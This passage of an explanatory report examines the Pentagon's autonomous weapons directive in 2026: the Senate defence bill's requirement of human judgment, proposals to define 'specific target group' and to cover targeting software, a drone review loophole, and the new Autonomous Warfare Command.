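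The Senate Armed Services Committee took a milder approach in its version of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share its safety tests with Congress. The committee took the phrase about human judgment from the directive without defining it, but if the bill became law, neither the Pentagon nor the president could drop the phrase alone.

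The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and its provisions can take effect only if both chambers keep them in the final act. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, thought any policy on AI might be out of date in six months, which is an argument for leaving the details to a directive. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried about the update because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by requiring by law that people decide on the use of force.

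In October a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects it surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

### What a new text might define better

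Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) proposed two changes. One was to define "specific target group" more precisely. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one.

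Just Security also called it uncertain whether "any armored vehicle" could count as a specific group, but the 2023 glossary excludes general classes and types. The scattered formation is a better example of an unclear case. A drone usually cannot tell whether a tank behind a barn belonged to the original group. If it attacks any tank of that model in the area, it is in effect attacking a type of target and has become an autonomous weapon in flight, without senior review. Hitting a different enemy tank would normally be lawful. The greater danger is hitting a friendly tank of the same model, or a vehicle that only looks like one.

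A time limit would be one way to close this gap. The drones would have to request new instructions or stop if the target group broke up or the sighting was older than a set number of minutes. The Pentagon would need to set the limit for each kind of target, because one that suits tanks would be far too strict for radars on a hilltop.

Just Security also proposed covering software that plans and carries out several steps of an attack, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". CSIS goes further and would treat the software that links sensors, commanders and launchers as a weapon system. The 2023 directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it covers a missile that homes in on one target but not a program that recommends a thousand. After the strike on the school in Minab, that distinction is hard to justify on grounds of risk.

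Full senior reviews might still be unsuitable for targeting software. Developers change this software often, and a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires two new reviews. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not examine every update carefully, and routine approval would mean little. Extending the directive's rules on testing, displays and training to targeting software would be easier than extending the senior review.

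Just Security also describes a weapon whose category depends on how people use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, who can step in while the drone operates by itself. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Under the 2023 directive, the need for review would depend on whether the drone has a mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. An army could avoid the review by buying the same drone with that mode disabled, then restore the mode later with new software. The commander would need approval for the change, but an outside observer would see no difference.

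### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, while the directive was overdue, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. It would be the 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands normally direct operations with weapons that the services have bought. This one would also have "service-like authorities", including some power to acquire weapons. Each service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

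Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine's experience was the need for a system that adapts, not the value of any one drone. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to connect troops directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, let them change equipment quickly, and create careers for specialists in autonomy. Parts of this plan resemble the Board's 2012 advice to let experience from the field shape new systems.

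Fast adaptation is harder to combine with the directive, because an approved autonomous weapon needs new senior reviews when its software or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. In Ukraine, both sides keep changing their jamming and drones to outdo each other, and a weapon updated at that pace could repeatedly qualify for a new review. The Pentagon could resolve this by approving a range of changes in advance, reviewing faster or reviewing less, options with very different effects on safety.

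The directive covers every part of the department, so it would apply to the new command. But it makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for developing weapons and submitting them for review. An update would have to say who does this for a command that both buys and uses autonomous weapons, and whether the officer who wants a weapon for an operation should also vouch for its tests.

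Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the preparations under the name Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo they sent to senior officials on 30 November. The memo sets dates of 31 December for conferring with Congress on the command's powers, 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander, and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".
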